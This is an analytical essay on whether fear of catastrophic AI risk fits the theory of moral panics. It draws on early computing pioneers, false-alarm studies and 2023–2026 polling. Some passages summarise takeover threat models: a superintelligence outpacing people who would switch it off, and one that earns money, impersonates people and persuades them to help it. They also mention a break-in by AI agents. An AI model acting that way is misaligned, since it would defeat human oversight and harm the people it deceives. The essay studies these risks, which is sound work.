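The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the institute, wrote that humanity cannot approach existential risks by trial and error. Thierer replied in 2023 that this doesn't make precaution the right default, and that Bostrom himself considers it unrealistic to halt technology everywhere. He argued that governments can track drones and uranium, but that the code behind an AI system is intangible and rival countries won't give up capabilities that their adversaries are developing. These serious practical difficulties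 show that control may fail, but they don't make the danger any smaller.

The 2024 paper's better answer is that the remedy could also be an error nobody can correct. Bostrom once suggested that people might have to wear a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras that would let the authorities watch for dangerous activity. A world government with that power might never give it up. This is a strong objection to global surveillance, but not to a law requiring companies to test models before releasing them.

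## The reply that the concern is warranted

People who take catastrophic AI risk seriously think none of the three theories explains their concern. They argue that a belief can be true wherever it came from, that past false alarms are weak evidence about AI, that sceptics choose which past alarms to compare AI with, and that nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. They also point out that pioneers of computing had the same worry decades before the public did.

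### Where the worry came from

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief by its origin instead of the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a poor source of chemical theories, but the structure was right, and other chemists could test it without knowing about the dream.

The fear that machines will take over has an equally unpromising source in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) cited the novel in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, where he considered what would happen if people built machines that could learn. He imagined a schoolmaster training one with two keys, for pleasure and pain. Once this worked, he thought, machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits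 by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's warnings from 1951, which allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but held that the human species would still feel "greatly humbled".

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an argument for the worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He observed that programs which learned to play draughts could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Machines also act faster than people can follow, so people may not understand a machine's strategy until it has finished. And a machine pursues its goal however foolish the results. If an owner programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity,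 unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that when people can't step in quickly enough, they had better be sure that the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want.

Wiener complained that people dismissed such dangers because they assumed that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. Grady and Castro assumed much the same in 2023, when they replied that ChatGPT could only parrot what people had written.

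The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described how a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces this idea to a 1959 paper. Good later named the process an intelligence explosion. In 1965, he called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Gizmodo points out that people who quote this sentence usually leave out the end, which adds the condition that the machine is docile enough to tell us how to control it. They also tend to omit the opening of the paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where Good wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

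These dates rule out some explanations of where the worry came from, such as marketing by OpenAI, which did not exist until 2015. But the three theories mostly try to explain how a fear spreads, and Wiener's article doesn't show why millions of people share his worry now. The pioneers had also been exposed to publicity about computers. Turing began his radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* by noting that people often described computers as "mechanical brains", and that most scientists probably thought this a newspaper stunt.

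Sceptics can add that Turing and Wiener both drew on Butler, so their views are not quite independent. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) also quotes Turing as calling the prospect "remote". An old fear can also be mistaken, as with the even older predictions that machines would put everyone out of work.

The origins of a belief do matter when it rests on testimony, as with the 2023 statement. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) doubt that self-interest explains as much of the concern as critics suppose. They are not neutral, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. They note that executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements stopped staff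 from warning regulators about safety risks, which a company that wanted to spread alarm would have little reason to do. Swoboda and colleagues also suggest that ChatGPT caused both the boom in investment and the rise in concern, so the concern need not have caused the boom.

### The coffeepocalypse argument

In 2024 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote a post about an argument he kept meeting. The latest example was an online thread about how people had once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe, so AI would be safe too. Alexander called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument. He compared it to reasoning that because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must also be a kind of fish. Since intelligent people kept making the argument, he looked for a reading on which it would work:

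- Perhaps the point is that most technologies turn out well. But people make the same argument with overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies.
- Perhaps it is that the world never ends, so prophets of doom have a terrible record. But most people who feared overpopulation didn't expect everyone to die, and events that kill millions do happen. Coffee has nothing to do with the end of the world anyway.
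- The example may be meant to prove that worried people can be wrong. That refutes only someone who is completely certain of disaster, and few people are.
- It may be meant to remind listeners of all the other panics they have heard of. Then someone has to show that false alarms are more common than dangers people ignored, such as tobacco and the painkiller OxyContin.
- Finally, coffee could be one small piece of evidence among many, in the way that good tanks are one reason to expect an army to win. But a person who goes looking for a false alarm is bound to find one, so finding it proves almost nothing.

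Alexander admitted that his own side argues like this too. He had once liked an anecdote from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. That story shows only that experts can be wrong about what is impossible. Alexander also noted that the fear of coffee wasn't so foolish. Kings had worried that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and coffee houses did help revolutionaries organise.

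Alexander's post rebuts arguments that rest on a single anecdote. It is less effective against sceptics who count many alarms, because the base rate of false alarms is evidence. Alexander replied that nobody has compared false alarms with ignored dangers, and that perhaps nobody can. If he is right, his own list of ignored dangers can't establish a base rate either.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, make better use of history. They examine an economic model in which people rely on AI agents, stop contributing to shared knowledge, and so cause it to collapse. The long record of similar alarms about the human mind is only one of their five objections. Another is that the result depends on how sharply people cut their own effort as AI improves, which the model's creators did not measure. The old alarms give some reason to doubt the model, but researchers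 could also measure how much effort people cut.

### Which past alarms to count

ITIF compares AI with novels and phonographs, while people who fear AI prefer to compare it with asbestos, leaded petrol and nuclear weapons. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. A case belongs to many groups at once, and each group has a different base rate.

Leaded petrol is a good case for the worried side because experts warned of the danger at the start. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925, where many of them predicted harm to health. An alcohol additive worked just as well, but the country chose lead and exported it to the rest of the world. For decades, the industry and scientists it paid did most of the research. By the mid-1970s, cars were putting about 200,000 tonnes of lead into the air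 every year in the United States, and about the same amount in Europe.

The same report contains the most systematic check on claims of false alarm. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* collected 88 cases of alleged overreaction by the authorities to a health or environmental risk, mostly from books and articles by critics of regulation. Only four qualified as real false alarms, meaning that regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the risk did not exist.

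| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm but regulators did nothing | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

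The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can do harm. Twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one died, from a virus similar to the one behind the pandemic of 1918. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December health officials had received reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and they suspended the programme because of a possible link to the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner still think Ford's decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time.

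Critics of regulation had supplied most of the cases, so the list should have contained many false alarms. It contained few, which is a serious problem for the view that most warnings are hysteria. But the strict definition of a false alarm excludes the scare over autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, because no government stopped the vaccinations, even though frightened parents kept their children from getting them. Many cases were also classed as uncertain, partly because it is hard to prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not a cause of cancer in humans. They accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

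The catalogue of disasters is also selective. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of its case studies are about ignored warnings, and its editors and advisers chose the topics. For the first volume, in 2001, they asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* named the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, as a candidate for later study. It is not among the 88 cases, which are mostly about chemicals, food and medicine.

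The result of Laplace's rule of succession, which gave about 2 percent after fifty false alarms in a row, depends heavily on the choice of list. If a sceptic counts as false all 11 unregulated alarms in the European review and the four that passed the test, and ignores the uncertain and mixed cases, 28 of the 43 remaining alarms are true, and the rule gives (28 + 1) ÷ (43 + 2), or about 64 percent. Neither figure is a sensible estimate for AI, and none of the 28 real risks came close to ending humanity.

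People who fear AI usually answer that AI is different from everything on both lists, as others said of earlier technologies. A claimed difference is more convincing if someone can check it. Wiener claimed that machines would find strategies their makers had not foreseen, which draughts programs were already doing and phonographs never did. But a program that surprises its maker at draughts is far from able to overpower humanity, and comparing AI with earlier technologies doesn't by itself show that one will lead to the other.

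### Harm that nobody can undo

Even someone who expects most alarms to be false may not want to wait and see. The expected cost of waiting is roughly

*p* × *h* × *T*,

where *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *h* is the harm it does each year, and *T* is the number of years before people stop it. With leaded petrol, about half a century passed before governments began to phase it out. They did stop it, though, and the lead in children's blood then fell quickly. After an extinction nobody could correct the mistake, so *T* has no end. Swoboda and colleagues write that if superintelligent AI does threaten human existence, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

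Sceptics reply that people can call almost any harm irreversible. *European Court of Justice ruling regarding new genetic engineering methods scientifically justified*, which defends strict rules on gene editing, warns of "irreversible and fatal harm" if governments neglect precaution. The Rio Declaration of 1992 reserved precaution for threats of "serious or irreversible damage", but *The “EU chemicals strategy for sustainability” questions regulatory toxicology* complains that people now invoke it without any demonstrated risk. If an endless *T* were enough, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would justify banning anything. Alexander concedes that reasoning about tiny chances of enormous disasters fails at some point, and that nobody has a good theory of where.

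This reply is right that irreversibility gives no information about *p*. The comparison with gene editing is less convincing. Opponents of a new crop have to show that the damage would be permanent, whereas everyone agrees that extinction is permanent and the dispute is over whether AI could cause it.

A better answer is that a catastrophe would not happen all at once. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument and reconstruct it from what several sceptics have said. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy, so people would have many chances to intervene. In 2016 Eric Schmidt suggested that people would notice if an AI was trying to wipe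 them out and would turn the computers off. He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly because people might misuse it.

Wiener had anticipated Schmidt's question, writing that when a machine works faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Swoboda and colleagues add that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, impersonate people and talk them into helping it. This follows fairly easily from their definition of a superintelligence as a machine that far exceeds people at almost everything, including persuasion, but it doesn't show that anyone will build one.

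They have more confidence in checkpoints that come before a superintelligence exists, and see the 2023 letter calling for a pause as an attempt to use one. But a checkpoint helps only if someone is worried enough to stop there. Pinker's advice, taken literally, amounts to a ban on building such a machine, and few of the AI laws that sceptics oppose go that far.

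## Does concern about AI meet the five criteria of a moral panic?

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI worries them. In 1994, Goode and Ben-Yehuda listed five criteria that an episode must meet to count as a moral panic. Almost any heated public argument shows a few signs of panic, so it helps to decide what would count for and against each criterion before looking at the evidence. The definitions here follow Critcher's summary.

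- **Concern.** People become more worried about what some group does and what will come of it. Polls, press coverage and lobbying are the usual evidence. Worry that changes how people vote or live counts for a panic. Agreeing with a pollster and then forgetting about it counts against.
- **Hostility.** People come to see the group as an enemy of respectable society. An identifiable group that others insult, punish or attack counts for a panic, and anger scattered over unrelated targets counts against.
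- **Consensus.** Society, or at least a large segment of it, agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's fault. Organised opposition counts against a panic, as does a split among experts or between parties.
- **Disproportionality.** Concern exceeds what the objective harm would justify. Inflated or invented figures count for a panic, and so does ignoring dangers that are just as great. Good evidence of serious danger counts against.
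- **Volatility.** Concern erupts suddenly and subsides as quickly. Worry that lasts for years counts against a panic.

### Worry that few people act on

Pollsters have asked Americans about human extinction from AI in several ways. In 2023 YouGov asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and MarketingProfs reports answers to the same question from late 2024. A YouGov survey for Yahoo News, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Two more polls are The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Quinnipiac poll came out three weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

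| Date | Source | Respondents | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | MarketingProfs | 1,110 adults | The same | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| October 2025 | SmarterArticles | 1,770 adults | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
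| May–June 2026 | The Argument | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood of extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The wording probably explains much of the range from 27 to 73 percent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can honestly say they are very concerned, because the outcome would be terrible. The Quinnipiac question is even easier to agree with, since it asks only whether AI could "potentially" threaten survival. Questions about likelihood also give very different answers. Fear is unlikely to have halved between October 2025 and June 2026, so neither 53 nor 27 percent is a reliable estimate of how many Americans expect AI to kill everyone.

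Few of those who do expect extinction treat it as urgent. In the poll by The Argument, only 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, and only about 2 percent thought it likely and ranked AI that high. The alarm of September 2026 doesn't seem to have changed this much. According to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters in the November midterms named the economy as the most important issue and about 3 in 10 named democracy, leaving roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found the economy, healthcare and the Iran war at the top of Gallup's list.

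A belief that hardly affects what people want from their government is weak evidence of panic, though a sceptic can reply that a panic doesn't have to top anyone's list of priorities. Cohen did not require people to rank the Mods and Rockers above the economy before he called the reaction to them a panic. Priorities can also change fast. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

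Everyday fears are more common than fear of extinction. In a 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, 84 percent of Americans were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83 percent about privacy, 79 percent about children's development and 41 percent about a technology ending the human race. In Britain, King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in April and found that 41 percent were afraid of AI and 48 percent would rather avoid it.

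People have tended to expect AI to harm others more than themselves. MarketingProfs reports that 72 percent of respondents in the late 2024 survey were not concerned about losing their job or working hours to AI, and that respondents expected worse effects on society and the economy than on their own lives. Critcher describes a similar pattern in the American alarm over missing children, when many people worried about child safety but thought the danger was to others. However, workers have become more worried about their own jobs. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 percent of workers now worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

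### Looking for the folk devil

The leaders of AI companies are the obvious candidates for public hostility. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in them, and 45 percent had none. But distrust is milder than hostility, and one poll can't show whether distrust has increased.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's definition requires only an enemy, but Garland, like Cohen, expects that enemy to be an outsider with little power, such as the Mods who came before the Margate magistrates. AI companies do not fit that description. New Humanist reported in its Winter 2025 issue that four in five Americans supported SB 1047, the California safety bill, but that lobbying by companies including OpenAI helped to defeat it.

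In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Those "people" could be criminals, foreign governments or AI companies, so the answer doesn't identify a folk devil. Writers accused of secretly using AI resemble Cohen's Mods much more closely, but their accusers are worried about honesty and art rather than extinction.

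Data centres attract the most open opposition. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one built locally and 48 percent were strongly opposed. Exit polls in November, reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), also found big majorities against them. However, a data centre doesn't fit the role of folk devil well, because society can't shame a building for being deviant. Residents may simply not want the noise or a higher electricity bill.

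Another candidate for the folk devil is the "doomers", people who think AI will probably destroy humanity. Critics of AI alarm often treat them as a quasi-religious sect that threatens progress. Doomers are few, and many people find them odd, so they resemble a traditional folk devil more than OpenAI does. But most of the public shares some of their worry and has shown little hostility toward them.

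Garland also suggests that some targets provoke so much anger because societies choose scapegoats onto which they can project their own guilt and mixed feelings, as when parents who worry that they have neglected their children rage at child abusers. Mixed feelings about AI are easy to find. According to SmarterArticles, 85 percent of people in the Yahoo News survey who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Perhaps some of those users are harsh on a novelist who uses one because they feel guilty about using one themselves, but nobody has shown this.

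### Protests and attacks in 2026

Until recently, fear of superintelligence had produced very little protest. New Humanist observed that climate change and nuclear weapons had led to mass demonstrations and sabotage, whereas activism on AI safety was "almost monastic" and took place mostly behind computer screens. The magazine suggested that AI's potential benefits discouraged protest, since it is hard to rally people against a technology that might cure a relative's cancer.

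Luccioni and LaCroix describe a different mood in 2026, with protests against AI in India, Britain and France. They report that activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and that vandals attacked Mila, the research institute in Montréal. Some news media called such incidents physical violence, but Luccioni and LaCroix call them damage to property.

The attackers' motives are less clear. The slogan at Mila was about data centres. Luccioni photographed graffiti on another Montréal building that included "FUCK AI", an anarchist symbol and the words "SOCIAL WAR ON THE SMART CITY". The graffiti suggests anger at surveillance or capitalism as much as at AI, and neither it nor the Mila slogan mentions extinction.

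Some unrest that looks like hostility to AI has other causes. French school students blockaded their lycées in 2026, and Luccioni and LaCroix connect those protests with public spending on AI infrastructure, but the students complained about long hours, understaffing and dilapidated buildings. An algorithm played a part, because the national university admissions platform was a major source of anxiety. But to call the blockades an uprising against AI would be to exaggerate, as the press did about the Mods and Rockers.

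### Agreement about rules, disagreement about extinction

Americans largely agree on AI policy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that 64 percent hold that view. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports from the same poll that eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 percent favour making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows them down. But only 30 percent thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down.

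None of this meets Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criterion of consensus, which requires agreement about the threat and who is to blame for it. A person can support safety standards for lifts without thinking that lift makers are enemies of society. There is no consensus of the kind they describe about extinction.

Experts disagree widely about the danger of AI, whereas Hall and colleagues wrote that in a moral panic the experts appear to talk "with one voice". New Humanist reports that the median respondent in a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a 5 percent chance that superintelligence, if anyone built it, would lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century. Hinton estimated a 10 percent risk within 30 years if governments did not regulate AI strongly. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought AI less likely than an asteroid to end humanity. AI also has organised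 defenders with allies in the White House, support that the Mods never had.

The public is dividing along ideological lines too. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was 44 percent among conservatives.

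Other worries about AI are less partisan. A study by Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, and that demographic traits explained only 8 percent of the differences between people. Both Republicans and Democrats worry about AI's effect on the environment, and PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that this concern grew over the past year. Neither party has a clear lead with voters on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51 percent of voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Republicans had a small lead in a different poll in September, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026).

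A lack of consensus may not rule out a moral panic. Garland thinks uncontested reactions have become rarer, and he treats the argument over British gun crime in 2007 as a classic moral panic even though politicians disagreed about what the shootings meant. But he distinguishes moral panics from culture wars, in which groups fight over whose values should prevail. If liberals and conservatives keep moving apart, fear of extinction will look more like part of a culture war.

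### Bursts of attention and years of worry

Researchers often use press coverage to trace the rise and fall of a panic. *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm* (Hier, 2002) reports that the sociologist Sheldon Ungar objected to this in 2001. He argued that coverage and new laws are poor substitutes for evidence about the public, because journalists and legislators are several steps removed from it. He wanted evidence of vigilante groups, boycotts or protests instead. Hier agrees that researchers often rely on such substitutes, but thinks Ungar neglects how the media shape what people believe.

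Long-run studies of coverage do at least show whether the subject appeared suddenly. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) cite an analysis by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of thirty years of *New York Times* articles about AI. It found that concern about losing control of AI had grown, and so had hope that AI would help in areas such as healthcare. The analysis was published in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so the boom in public interest around 2023 enlarged a worry that newspapers had already been reporting for years.

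The polling evidence is mixed. The share of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race fell by ten points between 2023 and late 2024, too large a drop to be sampling error. A later YouGov poll found that the share had risen again since March 2025. This looks a little like a panic that faded and returned, but even at the low point more than a third of Americans said they were concerned.

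The events of September 2026 are a useful test because attention to AI risk jumped within days. In a Yahoo News poll eleven months earlier, more than half of Americans had already said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 53 percent said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March. The number of people talking about AI risk seems to have risen much faster than the number who believed in it.

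Duration also counts against calling concern about AI a panic. Critcher notes that the first British panic over mugging lasted 13 months, while widespread concern about AI and extinction is now more than three years old. A defender of the theory could say that there were two panics, one in 2023 and one in 2026. Garland allows for such a series, in which each panic builds on the last, as with drugs. But if both short and long worries can meet the criterion, it no longer distinguishes panics from lasting concerns. The Pew Research Center's yearly surveys are better evidence on the separate question of whether fear declines as people get used to AI.

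### The criterion that decides the verdict

Suppose a town's water supply is poisoned. Residents are alarmed and furious with the water company, nearly all of them agree about the danger, and they calm down once engineers have cleaned the pipes. That episode meets four of the five criteria, but nobody would call it a moral panic, because the water really was poisonous.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda wrote that "the concept of moral panic rests on disproportionality". They argued that researchers have to study both a problem and how people define it, and their *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* still defends the concept on that basis. Some sociologists of their time thought that researchers could study only how people define a problem, which would mean that nobody could call a reaction excessive.

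To judge whether concern about catastrophic AI risk is disproportionate, someone has to estimate the danger, which polls can't do. New Humanist raises the possibility that campaigners have plucked their probabilities "from the ether". If so, they would resemble the campaigners who inflated the number of missing children. Reporters could check that number, but a critic who calls a 10 percent chance of extinction unsupported can't show in the same way that it's false. Until there is a better way to judge proportion, we can't say whether this concern meets the criterion, or whether it is a moral panic.

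### What makes a panic moral

Garland would add a moral element to the five criteria, meaning soul-searching and talk of wider decline. His example is the reaction to the shooting of several young people in south London in early 2007. Tony Blair, the prime minister, asked people not to treat the tragedy as a metaphor for the state of British society. Alan Duncan, an opposition politician, did treat it that way, declaring that Britain needed to be "recivilized" and listing failings that included obesity, cocaine, apathetic voters, children's allergies and a shortage of organ donors.

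Some everyday fears about AI have this moral quality, such as universities' alarm about the morals of students who use chatbots. Critics of a novelist who uses AI often seem to be mourning the lost value of human effort. Fear of extinction has less of this quality, because people can object to being killed by a machine without believing that society is in moral decline. Some campaigners do speak with religious fervour, and New Humanist suggests that preventing superintelligence has become a "sacred value" for them, which they refuse to weigh against any drawbacks. That may describe the most committed activists, but it hardly describes the voters who rank AI below healthcare.

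Goode and Ben-Yehuda later drew a related distinction between moral threats and material (physical) ones. Extinction is clearly a material threat. Cheating at university is mostly a moral threat, and air pollution from a data centre is mostly a material one.

Ungar argued more broadly in 2001 that risks such as nuclear power and climate change do not follow the moral panic pattern. In the panics that Cohen and Hall studied, the authorities accused people with little power, but after a nuclear accident the public accuses the company that ran the reactor and the officials who approved it. These companies and officials have their own lawyers and experts, so a long dispute about safety is more likely than a united outcry. Worry rises after each accident or alarming report, then falls without disappearing.

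Catastrophic AI risk fits this description much better than it resembles the case of the Mods and Rockers. The accused are rich companies, the experts disagree in public, and attention jumped after a resignation and a break-in by AI agents. But Ungar's argument does not show that the danger is real, because people can exaggerate the risks of a technology without having a moral panic about it.

### The scorecard

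"Everyday fears" here means worries about jobs, children, faked media, cheating, creative work and data centres. The last row is Garland's addition to the five criteria.

| Criterion | Catastrophic AI risk | Everyday AI fears |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Partly met. Many people say they are worried, but few give it priority. | Met. Majorities are worried about several of them, and some governments have halted data centres. |
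| Hostility | Weak. People distrust AI companies, which are powerful and not deviant. | Partly met. Anger is spread over several targets, and of these only accused writers are vulnerable. |
| Consensus | Not met. Experts disagree, and liberals and conservatives are moving apart. | Met for data centres and protecting workers, less clear for the rest. |
| Disproportionality | Open. | Open, and likely to differ from one fear to another. |
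| Volatility | Partly met. Attention comes in bursts, but the worry has lasted for years. | Not met so far. Worry about jobs and the environment was still growing in 2026. |
| Moral dimension | Weak outside a committed minority. | Strong for cheating and art, weak for electricity and water. |

The hunt for writers who secretly use AI is the strongest candidate for a moral panic on these criteria too. "Moral panic" would be a poor name for the fear of catastrophic risk, even if the danger turned out to be tiny. Sceptics would then be right that the public had exaggerated the danger, but they would need a different theory to explain why people did so.

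## Has fear of AI followed the predicted curve?

ITIF placed generative AI on its curve in May 2023. Pollsters have gone on asking people about AI ever since, so it is possible to compare the curve with what happened. Grady and Castro gave no numbers, but four predictions follow from what they wrote:

1. Fear falls as more people use the technology.
2. People who use it a lot are less afraid than people who don't.
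3. Media coverage of the dangers peaks and then declines.
4. Most of the specific fears turn out to be empty.

Testing a theory about public fear requires asking the public. Castro has advised governments not to let polls drive policy, but ITIF has itself used a Pew survey to support the model.

### More use, but no less concern

Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The answers in the table come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026). The figures for AI use come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), except the 2024 figure, which comes from *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026).

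| Year | More concerned | More excited | Under-30s more concerned | Adults who use chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 31% | ChatGPT did not exist |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 29% | ChatGPT was two weeks old |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 42% | Under 22% (ChatGPT only) |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 39% | 33% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 47% | 34% (ChatGPT only) |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 55% | 49% (ChatGPT 44%) |

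Concern jumped by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has hardly changed since, while chatbot use rose from a third of adults to half. The small changes in concern after 2023 are about the size of the sampling error. According to the Pew Research Center (2026) questionnaire, the wording of the question about concern changed after 2021, but the new wording produced almost the same result in December 2022 as the old wording had in 2021, so it can't explain the jump. Pew also changed its question about chatbots in 2026, so the exact growth in use is less certain.

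The question measures the balance between concern and excitement, so someone who only loses excitement can move into the "more concerned" group without becoming more afraid. Pew's question about jobs doesn't have this problem. The share of Americans who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026.

The age groups are harder to reconcile with the model than the totals. Americans under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots (66 percent do), and their concern has also risen the most, from 31 to 55 percent. It rose eight points in the past year, although their use of ChatGPT did not grow noticeably. Only 42 percent of people aged 50 to 64 use chatbots, yet their concern has fallen as ITIF would expect. In 2023, 59 percent of them were more concerned than excited, and that share has dropped in every survey since, to 47 percent.

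In 2024 men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that this gap had closed by February 2026. Women were still more pessimistic, with 43 percent expecting AI to harm society, compared with 36 percent of men. Men are slightly more likely to use chatbots daily, which might explain some of the difference.

Results from other countries fit ITIF's prediction better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from a Stanford University institute, uses polls that the research company Ipsos ran in 30 countries. In many of them, the share of people who think that the benefits of AI outweigh the drawbacks grew between 2022 and 2025. AI use also spread over roughly the same period. In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that two in three people across 21 countries had used an AI tool in the past year, a much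 larger share than in 2023 and 2024.

This is the best evidence that people view AI more favorably as they become familiar with it, but they can think AI is worth having and still be nervous about it. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, half of the people in a 32-country survey said AI products made them nervous. In Britain, 62 percent were nervous and 29 percent were excited.

### Are heavy users less afraid?

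In most surveys, people who use AI think better of it than people who don't. The Tony Blair Institute's *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (2025) reports that 56 percent of Britons who had never used AI saw it as a risk, compared with 26 percent of those who used it weekly. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) finds the same pattern in an American survey from August 2024, after controlling for age, gender, race, education, income, place and politics. Its estimate implies that a user's odds of giving a more negative answer were about 42 percent lower than those of a similar non-user. AI experts, who presumably know the technology best, are more positive still. In Pew surveys described in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 56 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States, compared with 17 percent of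 the public.

None of this shows that using AI makes people less afraid. People who already like the idea of AI are more likely to try it and to make a career of it. According to the transport study, its data can't separate the two explanations.

A rough calculation suggests that a good deal of the difference is down to who chooses to use AI. Suppose that weekly use really did cut the share of people who see AI as a risk from 56 to 26 percent. Then for every 100 non-users who took it up, 30 would stop seeing it as a risk. American chatbot use rose by 16 percentage points between 2024 and 2026, so if the same effect applied there, concern should have fallen by

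0.16 × 30 ≈ 5 points.

Fear of AI rose by one point. The comparison is crude because it mixes two countries and two questions, and many of the new American users don't use chatbots every week. Bad news about AI could also have cancelled out a real calming effect. Still, Pew could have detected a five-point fall.

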